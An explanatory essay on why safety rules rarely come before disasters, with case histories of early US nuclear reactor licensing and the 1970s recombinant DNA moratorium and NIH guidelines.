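# When safety rules come before disaster: the conditions, the historical cases and advanced AI

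## What counts as a safety rule that came before disaster, and why is it rare?

Governments usually write safety rules after something has gone wrong. The first United States federal regulation to protect public health, in 1832, aimed to stop steamship boilers from exploding. Percival's *Risk, Uncertainty and Precaution* describes the same pattern in later American laws. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites in 1980, after buried chemicals had contaminated homes at Love Canal. A 1986 law on disclosing chemical hazards followed the gas leak at Bhopal, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed the Exxon Valdez tanker spill.

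A few safety rules are usually described as coming before the disaster that people feared. Regulators licensed nuclear reactors, biologists restricted recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from one organism into another), and NASA quarantined the Apollo crews. Governments also limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, banned human cloning and heritable genome editing, and outlawed blinding laser weapons. Since 2023, legislators have been writing laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Whether those laws belong in the same group depends on what, if anything, the older rules had in common.

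### Harm, hazard and disaster

Disputes about whether a rule came in time are often disputes about definitions, so an invented example is useful. Suppose a firm starts selling a new warehouse cooling fluid that breaks down into a poisonous gas when it overheats. In the first year, a university chemist publishes a warning. In the second, a repairman inhales some of the gas and spends two nights in hospital. In the third, the government requires a gas alarm in every warehouse and forbids large tanks near housing. In the fifth, engineers burst a tank on a test range and measure how far a lethal cloud drifts. In the eighth, a tank splits open in a neighbouring country that never passed such a rule, killing three hundred people.

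The *hazard* is the specific way a technology could cause harm, which in this story is hot fluid turning into gas near people. *Harm* is any injury, death or damage that the hazard causes, however small, so the repairman's stay in hospital counts. A *disaster* is harm so large and so public that it forces a political response by itself. An *anticipatory rule* is a safety rule that exists before the disaster it should prevent and that is either binding or obeyed by nearly everyone anyway. The third-year rule came one year after the first harm and five years before the first disaster, so it is fair both to criticise the government for waiting until a man was in hospital and to praise it for acting before the catastrophe.

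A rule is also a reaction if the disaster happened abroad. If a third country copies the rule in the ninth year, it is still reacting to the disaster, though nobody there has yet breathed the gas. Similarly, the American disclosure law of 1986 was a reaction to the disaster in Bhopal, India.

A rule can also be early for one hazard and late or useless for another. The Oil Pollution Act dealt almost entirely with tankers, because a tanker had just run aground. The next great American spill, in 2010, came from the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform. The Act had capped liability for offshore facilities at $75 million plus the cost of removing the oil.

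Slow harm fits these definitions badly. Lead in petrol damaged public health for decades, but most of the damage was invisible, and no single event among the general public forced legislators to act. The limits that the US Environmental Protection Agency set in 1973 might therefore count as anticipatory under the definition, although they plainly came late. Judging whether a rule came early requires the date of the first harm as well as the date of the first disaster.

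A worse difficulty is that when an anticipatory rule works, the disaster never happens, so the record looks the same as if the hazard had been imaginary. A *false alarm* is a warning that leads to precaution against a hazard that later proves absent or negligible. A *negative case* is a technology about which people had early warnings but made no early rule. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a pair of reports on such histories, consists mostly of negative cases, which the agency calls "false negatives". But the agency was looking for late lessons, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often governments act in time.

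### Why rules usually come late

Waiting for trouble before making a rule can be reasonable, because people learn most things by trying something, watching what happens and correcting it. Soon after farmers began using chemical insecticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists tested whether the spray was to blame by enclosing a tree and some bees in a net and spraying as usual. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling orchardists to spray only after the trees had finished blossoming. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) tell this story in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States handled five technological risks, and admit that trial and error worked better for pesticides than they had thought possible.

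Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue in *Risk and Safety* that preventing a harm requires knowing what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. They think this is often impossible, so as a general policy they prefer what they call resilience, in which a society builds up wealth, knowledge and organisation that will help against whatever harm occurs. But Wildavsky grants in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, so the remaining disagreement is about how often and for which hazards.

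The politics also favour delay. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson describes a pattern in which the benefits of a new technology tend to be concrete and immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are more often unexpected, slow to arrive and spread over everybody. Before any accident, then, a regulator has to weigh a product that people can see and buy against an injury that is still conjecture.

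Those who would pay for the precaution are also easier to organise than those it would protect. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in 1965. A few firms that each face a large cost have good reason to lobby, while a citizen who faces a small risk has almost none. Nearly all American environmental statutes allow agencies to act before they have definitive proof of harm, but according to Percival, the agencies usually wait for the proof, partly because of pressure from the industries they regulate.

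The US workplace safety agency took ten years to lower the legal limit on workers' exposure to benzene, a carcinogen. It tried in 1977, but one court ruled that it had not shown an emergency, and in 1980 the Supreme Court required it to show a significant risk before lowering the limit. In 1987 the agency adopted the same limit it had sought in 1977, and by then the evidence was so strong that nobody challenged the limit in court.

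A disaster removes these obstacles for a while, because voters see on the news that the conjectured harm is real. In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott describe American law as changing mostly in brief policy "windows", after which Congress may leave a subject alone for years or decades. They add that legislatures and agencies have been slowing down while technology speeds up. Even REACH, the European Union regulation that makes firms register chemicals and supply safety data, arose partly from several highly visible food safety failures, according to the political scientist David Vogel, whom Percival cites.

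### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of the timing problem comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to Croy's summary in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that the effects exist or will exist and can still change the technology. Collingridge thought that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are plain, control has "become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

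His example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the effects were obvious, decades later, the car was entrenched because other technologies had grown up around it, and changing one of them meant changing many others.

Croy argues that foresight comes in degrees, so an anticipatory rule need not be a lucky guess, as it would be if the dilemma always held. A forecaster could do far better with the electric car in 1990 than with the petrol car in 1908, because so much about the electric car was already familiar. Parson makes a similar point from a wider range of cases. A new technology may cause harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emits a gas that chemists have studied for a century. In his reading, regulators have struggled most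 where scientists had only just discovered the mechanism of harm, and a new mechanism predicts difficulty better than a new technology does.

Parson also finds that strong control can make up for weak knowledge. Regulators may not understand every way a complex plant could fail, but they can insist on several layers of protection if a few competent operators run all the plants. For the most extreme hazards, he cautions that if experts cannot estimate the risk at all, a good outcome may reflect either wise management or luck.

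Collingridge advised people to accept their ignorance and stay able to correct their mistakes, by choosing technologies whose errors show quickly and cost little to undo, and by keeping several options open. Croy replies that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the errors will be. This seems right, and it applies to early rules too, since even a rule that only preserves the chance to act later depends on a guess about the size of the hazard.

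### When trial and error fails

Morone and Woodhouse argue that trial and error works well when errors are bearable and people learn of them fairly promptly, in a form they can interpret. The beekeepers' problem met both requirements, but Morone and Woodhouse give several reasons why many modern hazards do not.

Some "trials" cover a very large area, or the whole globe, so an error puts billions of people at risk. Some damage is irreversible or nearly so. A contaminated aquifer, for example, can take centuries to recover. Evidence may also come slowly. Researchers needed about twenty-five years to gather persuasive evidence against DDT, and longer for lead and asbestos, while exposure continued. There may also be too many hazards to watch. American firms were using more than sixty thousand chemicals commercially when the book appeared, and just collecting the information needed to rank them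 might have overwhelmed the regulators.

This narrows the disagreement with Wildavsky. Resilience depends on a society surviving the harm, noticing it and still being able to change course. When those conditions hold, waiting may well cost less than acting in advance, but they may not hold for a hazard that is global, irreversible or slow to appear.

Morone and Woodhouse regard full prediction as hopeless for complex technologies, much as the Wildavskys do. They advise regulators to make errors survivable first, then keep learning by trial and error with that protection in place. One means is *containment*, physical or biological barriers that keep a hazard from reaching the public. Another is a *moratorium*, a temporary halt to an activity, which can give researchers time to run tests. The authority then loosens the rule if the results are reassuring and tightens it if they are alarming.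 The ban on tanks near housing in the warehouse story requires only the assumption that a tank will eventually split, not a forecast of when.

On this view, regulators need much less knowledge to write an early rule than the Collingridge dilemma suggests. The rule still imposes a burden, which has no natural limit because a regulator can always add another precaution. Morone and Woodhouse accept that analysis cannot determine when a technology is safe enough, and that the question is political. They limited their study to threats that could kill thousands of people a year, as opposed to tens or hundreds.

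### Four dates and a list of hypotheses

Four dates show where a rule falls in the history of a hazard. The first is the first serious warning, when someone with relevant expertise publicly describes the hazard. In the warehouse story, this happens in year one. The first harm comes in year two, and the first binding rule in year three. The size of the hazard becomes known in year five, when the engineers burst their tank. If a voluntary pledge or moratorium comes before the binding rule, it needs its own date.

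A rule made before the first harm is anticipatory in the strong sense, and one made between the first harm and the first disaster is anticipatory in a weaker sense. The fourth date, when scientists measured the hazard, shows whether a government acted on established facts or on a conjecture. Acting on established facts deserves credit but is less remarkable. If the measurements show no hazard, the rule was a response to a false alarm, however sensible it looked at the time.

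An *enabling condition* is a circumstance that may make an anticipatory rule more likely. Each of the following is a hypothesis:

- Credible scientists give a vivid warning, with a specific mechanism and an outcome that people dread.
- Experts already understand how the damage would come about, even if the technology is new.
- Only a few firms, laboratories or states carry on the activity, so that an authority can watch them and they can reach agreement among themselves.
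- There is a *control point*, something that the technology's users cannot do without and that an authority can withhold, such as a licence, a grant, a material or a chip.
- The precaution is cheap for those who must take it.
- There is a *substitute*, another product or method that gives most of the same benefit without the hazard.
- Containment is feasible, so that the activity can continue under the rule.
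- Researchers can test the hazard under controlled conditions and revise the rule in the light of what they find.
- The technology is not yet entrenched, and no large industry or body of users depends on it.

Some of these conditions overlap. For instance, an activity with few participants often has a control point too. Several of the conditions come from Parson and from Morone and Woodhouse, who derived them partly from nuclear power, recombinant DNA and the ozone layer, so those three cases can illustrate them but cannot independently confirm them.

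## How were nuclear reactors regulated before any accident harmed the public?

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms of uranium or plutonium. The fragments, called fission products, are intensely radioactive and build up in the fuel while the reactor runs. The first American regulators feared that the fuel would overheat and melt, releasing a cloud of fission products that would drift over the people living nearby. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946, began reviewing reactor designs for this hazard in 1947. In August 1957 it granted the first operating licence for a privately owned reactor. By then accidents in the weapons programme had killed workers, but no American reactor accident had harmed the public.

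### Trials on paper

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government kept a monopoly over fissionable material and the plants that made or used it, so reactor safety was handled within the government. In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee of outside experts, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), an official history of early reactor regulation, reports that some of Teller's friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The committee could only advise, but the AEC referred every safety question to it.

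Teller ruled out trial and error for reactors. He reasoned that a mistake in making a car might kill ten people and one in an aeroplane's safety devices might kill 150, but one that released a reactor's radioactive load in the wrong place could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper". The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment to prevent it. The members then tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse, and if they could, they judged the designer's analysis inadequate.

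The first engineer on the committee thought that safeguards should be based on experience, but there was almost none, and he resigned after one meeting. The committee responded by assuming that almost everything in a reactor had gone wrong and working out how far away people would have to live. The engineer's objection is similar to the Wildavskys' doubts about preventing harm in advance.

By 1948 it had a formula for the empty zone around a reactor. If *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts, the radius in miles is

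*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

The formula assumed that half the fission products would escape into the open air, since the early reactors had no containment buildings. It allowed for weather and evacuation time, but a person at the edge of the zone would still have received an extremely severe dose of radiation. A reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat needed a zone with a radius of one mile. A plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, about the size of a large modern one, would have needed a radius of seventeen miles.

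A second zone, in which at most ten thousand people could live, surrounded the empty zone. It also grew with the reactor's power, but the committee had no formula for its size because the danger in each direction depended on local winds, water and earthquakes.

The AEC had planned to build a reactor for testing materials at Argonne National Laboratory, just outside Chicago, where the laboratory's scientists could easily use it. The committee ruled that the reactor was too powerful for the site. The laboratory's director accepted the ruling, although according to Morone and Woodhouse he could have been expected to fight it. He remarked that for a country with so much land and money "a very conservative attitude on safety is not an unnecessary luxury", and he proposed a remote site for testing all new reactors. In May 1949 the AEC approved a site in the Idaho desert, about forty miles from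 the nearest city.

The committee was more accommodating towards General Electric's Knolls laboratory, near Schenectady in New York State. Knolls wanted to build an equally powerful reactor about ten miles from any heavily populated area. Moving the reactor to Idaho might have ended the laboratory's reactor research, which the committee thought would be "disastrous to the leadership of the United States in atomic energy". It reluctantly agreed that a site near Schenectady might do. The Knolls scientists then proposed to enclose the reactor in a gas-tight steel sphere, strong enough to withstand an explosion in the core followed by a chemical fire in its sodium coolant. This was the first containment of the kind that nearly all later American power reactors had. It came out of a bargain in which Knolls, wanting to stay near a town, had a reason to invent a partial substitute for distance.

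### Licensing private reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly and let companies own reactors. It also made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. Members of Congress had considered creating two agencies but decided there were too few nuclear experts to staff both. Many people at the AEC worried more about too much regulation than too little. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, feared that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

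A company needed permission to build a reactor and again to operate it. To apply for a construction permit, it submitted a hazards summary report that described the site, the design, possible accidents and the equipment meant to stop them. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had succeeded Teller's committee in 1953, reviewed the report before the commissioners decided whether to grant the permit. When the plant was finished, the company submitted a final report, and the staff and the committee reviewed that too before the commissioners granted an operating licence.

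The legal test was vague. The applicant had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not endanger the public, but the AEC had few detailed standards for judging this because nearly every design was new. It could also issue a conditional permit while important safety questions were still open, if the company was likely to answer them before the reactor ran. This was sensible for an immature technology, since a company could do research while it built. But it also created a version of the Collingridge dilemma, because by the time the answers came in, the company would have spent its money, and if they were bad, the AEC would have to refuse a finished plant.

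Nobody could run a reactor without the AEC's consent, because the government still owned all reactor fuel and lent it to operators, who needed a separate licence to hold it.

### The Fermi reactor

The conflict between the AEC's two jobs became public in 1956. A group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type that turns ordinary uranium into plutonium at least as quickly as it uses up its fuel. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The closest thing to a prototype was a much smaller experimental reactor in Idaho, whose core had partly melted during a test in November 1955.

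The advisory committee wrote on 6 June that there was too little information to give assurance that the companies could run the reactor at this site "without public hazard". It asked for a larger programme of experiments and said it could not tell whether the results would arrive in time. The members disagreed about how likely the experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on the project, was about 95 per cent confident that they would, while the confidence of some of his colleagues was as low as 50 per cent.

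Three weeks later the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, defended the slow progress of private nuclear power before a House subcommittee. He mentioned that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisory committee's conclusions into the record. When the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for the full letter, the AEC offered it only in confidence, and the Joint Committee sent it back.

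The AEC's staff agreed with the advisers about what was unknown but were more hopeful that the companies could find the answers. On 1 August the commissioners approved a conditional permit by three to one, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he thought waiting might delay a very important programme.

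The permit did not allow the reactor to operate, and the companies had promised to do many of the experiments that the advisory committee wanted, so the AEC did not simply overrule its advisers. The committee's chairman told his colleagues he thought the AEC had not gone against their advice. But an agency that only regulated reactors would have had much less reason to hurry. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, and three trade unions petitioned it to suspend the permit. Anderson also raised the idea of separating regulation from promotion. The AEC replied that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good scientists, and it kept both jobs until Congress broke it up in the 1970s.

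### The worst case and who would pay for it

Private companies also needed insurance. In 1956 American insurers formed pools that could offer about $60 million of cover for each reactor, four times the most they had ever offered any other industry. The companies building reactors said this was too little. A General Electric executive told Congress that without government protection his company would stop work on a large plant it was building at Dresden, Illinois.

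The Joint Committee asked the AEC to study how bad an accident could be, and scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory led the work. Their March 1957 report, WASH-740, considered a hypothetical reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about thirty miles from a large city. In the worst case, half of the fission products escaped from the containment building. Depending mostly on the weather, this could kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage. The scientists added that a very unlucky combination of conditions could do even more damage.

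They were much less sure how likely such an accident was. Some of the experts they consulted refused to give a number. Those who agreed put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion per reactor per year. The report, which came ten years after Teller's committee first met, warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

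Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act later in 1957. Under the Act, the government would pay up to $500 million in claims beyond a reactor's private insurance, and the companies would owe nothing above the combined total. With $60 million of insurance, that total was about a twelfth of the property damage in the worst case. The AEC had asked for unlimited government cover because it saw no sound basis for any particular ceiling. Mazuzan and Walker found that the Joint Committee's staff director had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

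Representative Chet Holifield objected that the Act would encourage companies to take undue risks with the public's safety. He had a point, since an insurer's refusal to cover a plant limits where and how a company can build it. The insurers had said that reactors would be insurable only if strict licensing continued. Anderson used the bill to add some of the reforms he had wanted since the Fermi dispute. The Act gave the advisory committee permanent legal status, required it to publish its reports and made the AEC hold a public hearing on each reactor. Holifield proposed barring the AEC from licensing a reactor if the committee's report was adverse, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the idea.

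### From distance to containment

Electricity is expensive to transmit, so utilities wanted their reactors near cities. The 1948 formula would have required an empty radius of eight or nine miles around the planned 200-megawatt Dresden plant. Consolidated Edison built a larger plant, Indian Point, twenty-four miles from the centre of New York City. The AEC accepted such sites because the reactors had containment buildings.

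The AEC then had to decide what the containment buildings should withstand. It chose the "maximum credible accident", the most severe one that it thought could really happen. Planning for the worst conceivable accident would have meant putting reactors hundreds of miles from any town. For the water-cooled reactors that came to dominate the American industry, Morone and Woodhouse describe two versions of the maximum credible accident. In one, a sudden surge in the chain reaction damaged the fuel and burst a main cooling pipe. In the other, a main pipe snapped and the emergency cooling then failed. The AEC calculated the most extreme consequences and asked whether the containment would keep the radiation from the public. It left out accidents that it considered incredible, such as the bursting of the steel vessel that holds the core. The approach therefore depended heavily on the AEC's judgement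 of what was credible, which was based on very little operating experience.

In 1958 the advisory committee considered a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, close to a growing town. The company estimated that in the maximum credible accident, a person who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours could receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. The AEC official in charge of hazard reviews said later that year that he would be concerned by any dose above 200 rems. The committee approved the site after asking for tighter containment and more empty land, and admitted that it was relaxing its earlier practice.

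In 1959 the AEC proposed a general siting rule that required an empty zone with a radius of only half a mile to three-quarters of a mile around larger reactors. The industry objected even to this, mainly because fixed numbers would be hard to change later, and the AEC withdrew the proposal. In 1962 it adopted interim guidelines for applicants on how to calculate the size of an empty zone, the size of a thinly populated zone around it that people could leave quickly, and the minimum distance to the nearest densely populated centre.

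By the late 1950s the AEC required reactors on land to have both containment and measures to prevent accidents. The navy had concentrated on prevention because it could not put its submarine reactors in the desert or fit a large containment shell into a submarine. Its engineers used parts that could survive much worse conditions than they expected and installed backups for every important function.

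### Why the scheme changed in 1966 and 1967

In the early 1960s the largest operating American reactor generated about 200 megawatts. Utilities then began to order much bigger ones, including twenty-one in 1966 that were about six times as powerful. Fission products keep giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so if the emergency cooling failed in one of these large reactors, the fuel might melt through the steel vessel and then through the floor of the containment building.

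Engineers proposed stronger buildings, double or triple shells, and a "core catcher", a water-cooled steel device underneath the reactor. But nobody knew how a large molten core would behave, and a core catcher would not help if rising pressure burst the building. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could have kept its old guarantee by refusing to license any reactor too large to contain. But utilities had already ordered about thirty such reactors, and in 1967 the AEC decided to rely mainly on preventing core melts. Emergency cooling systems, which had been designed for fairly small leaks, now had to cope with a complete break in the largest pipe, and each system needed its own backup.

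Regulators found the new approach much harder to apply. Under the old one, they only had to argue about the worst accident and the strength of a building. Now they had to anticipate every credible way an accident might begin. They had to estimate, for example, how hot the fuel would get after a pipe broke and whether the emergency water would reach it in time. Some of these estimates were almost impossible to make without melting a real core. Critics could always suggest another combination of failures, and nobody could prove that regulators had considered them all.

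Costs rose as the AEC and its successor kept changing their design requirements. A 1974 AEC study estimated that reactors due to open in the early 1970s took about 3.5 hours of labour per kilowatt of capacity to build, and that those due in the early 1980s would take 8.5. Design changes to prevent accidents explained only part of the increase, and the industry complained that many of these changes did not improve safety.

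The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 was an awkward test of the decision. Regulators had concentrated on large, sudden breaks, but this accident happened because a small valve stuck open and operators, misled by an instrument, shut off the emergency water. Prevention failed and part of the core was badly damaged, but the containment building trapped most of the fission products that escaped from the fuel. The average radiation dose to people within fifty miles was less than 1 per cent of their yearly dose from natural sources.

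### What made such early rules possible

The government's monopoly probably mattered most. In 1949 the AEC moved a reactor from Chicago to Idaho at the taxpayer's expense, with the approval of the director of the laboratory that lost it. Ten years later it could not get private companies to accept a fixed distance of less than a mile for the same hazard. The comparison is imperfect because containment had since made distance less valuable, but it suggests that the strictest rules came when the regulator owned the reactors and nobody had to earn a profit from them.

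The scientists also understood the hazard unusually well. During the war they had built reactors to make plutonium for bombs and had kept them away from towns. They knew what fission products were and what radiation did to people, so they could work out what a release would do before one had ever happened. The public had first heard of atomic energy through Hiroshima, so it needed little persuading that the technology was dangerous.

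There was also no established industry to resist regulation. When the AEC wrote its rules for licensing reactor operators in 1955, they immediately applied to only four people in the country. Companies that entered later knew the terms in advance, and they had their own reason to be careful, because everyone in the field recognised that one bad accident could destroy the business. But the lack of an industry also worked against strict rules, because the AEC badly wanted one to exist. Its officials were making concessions to companies that had barely started building.

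Some of the engineering knowledge came from earlier disasters. A reactor core sits inside a pressure vessel, and in 1915, after a century of boiler explosions, an American engineers' society had adopted its first code for building such vessels safely. The designers of the first commercial reactors started from this code, and in 1963 the society added a section for nuclear vessels.

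## Why did biologists restrict recombinant DNA research before anyone was hurt?

To make recombinant DNA, scientists use enzymes to cut the DNA of one organism, such as a frog, and splice a fragment into a carrier called a vector. The vector is usually a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosomes. The scientists then put the vector into a bacterium, which copies the frog DNA along with its own as it multiplies.

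Biologists first copied recombinant DNA in bacteria in 1973, and biologists themselves called for restrictions on the work. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that was its main funder, issued safety rules, although nobody was known to have fallen ill from it. No agency controlled the research by owning the materials or licensing the laboratories, the way the Atomic Energy Commission controlled reactors.

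### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, took a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She told the class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn hamsters, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). The bacteria would copy the genes, and she could use the copies to study how the virus causes cancer.

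One of the teachers, Robert Pollack, was appalled, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If bacteria carrying tumour genes got into a laboratory worker, they might settle there, spread to other people and perhaps give them cancer. Millions of people had already received SV40 by accident in early polio vaccines, and *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reports no indication that it had harmed them. But nobody knew what SV40's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

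Pollack contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. He and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* asking scientists to consider whether such experiments needed to be done at all. They never sent it because they were afraid that the laboratory's director, James Watson, would retaliate (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*).

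Mertz gave up the project. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), she was already uneasy about genetic engineering and thought society should decide what to do with it. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he suspended the work that winter after consulting the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. By then his colleague David Jackson had joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube, but nobody in the laboratory put the hybrid into a living cell.

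Berg's restraint could not stop other researchers from going ahead. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis discovered that an enzyme called *Eco*RI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, which made it easy to join almost any two pieces. When someone at a meeting that August asked Mertz whether she had put her hybrid DNA into bacteria, she said she had sterilised it instead. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the method to put recombinant plasmids into *E. coli*. They became the legal inventors of gene cloning, which Mertz might have done first if she had not held back.

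Berg also helped organise a conference on the dangers of tumour viruses, held in January 1973 at Asilomar in California. Francis Black of Yale argued there that even five or ten deaths "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save. Berg then had his own staff's blood tested. All of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant the virus had already entered their bodies, though none was ill. Ordinary laboratory practices evidently would not contain a new organism.

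### The moratorium

In June 1973 Boyer described the new experiments at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Most of those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested a committee to study the problem. The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee.

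By the time the committee met in April 1974, Cohen, Boyer and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had copied frog DNA in *E. coli*. If bacteria could copy frog DNA, they could probably also copy a gene for a toxin or a tumour. That July, the committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

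The Berg letter, as it became known, also advised scientists not to add any animal DNA to bacteria "lightly", because much of it contains sequences found in tumour viruses. It asked NIH to set up a committee to test the hazards by experiment and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. The eleven signers admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

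Many scientists protested, but everybody observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It helps explain this that the field was tiny and that Cohen and Boyer were among the signers. The halt covered only some experiments, and with a meeting already planned, obeying it probably meant giving up several months of work. Most biologists would also need government grants afterwards, and NIH set up the committee on guidelines that October.

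### Asilomar, February 1975

The second Asilomar conference, the one now usually meant by the name, was held to decide whether to end the moratorium and, if so, on what terms. About 150 people came, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and four lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). One of the lawyers, Alex Capron, recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the scientists queued for the payphone during breaks, mostly to tell colleagues about exciting new results.

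The organisers wrote a draft statement on the last night, and the participants voted on it piece by piece the next morning. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. The published version, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), proposed matching containment to the estimated risk on a four-level scale. The estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so the precautions should start strict and change as evidence came in. The biologists could therefore agree on what to do without agreeing on how large the hazard was, much as Morone and Woodhouse recommend.

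The organisers thought the most useful barrier would be biological. If the bacteria and vectors were too weak to survive outside the laboratory, a leak would matter much less. They also listed experiments that nobody should yet attempt even with the best barriers available, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make something harmful.

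### How the NIH guidelines worked

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, after a public hearing in February. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines gave each permitted experiment two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the bacterium.

The laboratory ratings ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant standard good practice for a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added special procedures and safety cabinets, and P3 also required lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air would leak in and not out. P4 was a sealed facility of the kind scientists used for the deadliest germs.

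The biological ratings applied to K12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut. Ordinary K12 with an approved type of vector counted as EK1. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the vector and show in laboratory tests that no more than one in a hundred million bacteria would keep the inserted DNA alive outside special conditions. If someone spilled a billion bacteria, about ten might keep it alive. EK3 required tests in animals and, if necessary, people to show the same result. By January 1977, NIH had certified a few EK2 systems but had received no applications for EK3.

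The two ratings then depended on where the DNA came from. The guidelines were strictest about "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist chops up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the unsorted fragments. Singer lists the requirements, some of which were:

| Source of the DNA | Laboratory and bacterium |
|---|---|
| Primates, including humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
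| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Primate DNA ranked first because it was the most likely to contain a dormant virus that could infect humans, or a gene that would work in the human body. DNA from bacteria that already swapped genes with *E. coli* ranked last because the same combinations had probably occurred in nature.

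Suppose a biochemist in 1977 wants to study the chicken gene for an egg-white protein. If she does a "shotgun" experiment, which starts with all of the chicken's DNA, she needs a P3 laboratory and an EK2 bacterium, such as χ1776, a certified strain that Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had bred to depend on unusual nutrients and to die in bile. If she first purifies the gene until it makes up 99 per cent of her sample, and shows that the sample contains no harmful genes, she can lower one of the two ratings by a step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. If she does the shotgun experiment, she can move the bacteria that carry her gene to P2 with EK1 once she has thoroughly studied the inserted DNA and found it harmless.

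She would have to estimate the hazard in her grant application and include a certificate that her university had the right facilities. The scientists who reviewed her application for NIH would check her estimate and could refer any dispute to the agency's advisory committee.

The guidelines banned cloning DNA from the more dangerous classes of germs, cloning genes for very potent toxins such as botulinum, making plant diseases more virulent, and releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. They also banned giving a microbe resistance to a drug if this might compromise the drug's use as a treatment. Britain's guidelines were broadly similar but did not ban any experiments outright.

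NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding, so at first they applied only to research it supported. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the scientists they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but the guidelines never became law, and private companies could ignore them. Setting conditions on grants was a good way to control the research as long as nearly all of it took place in universities.

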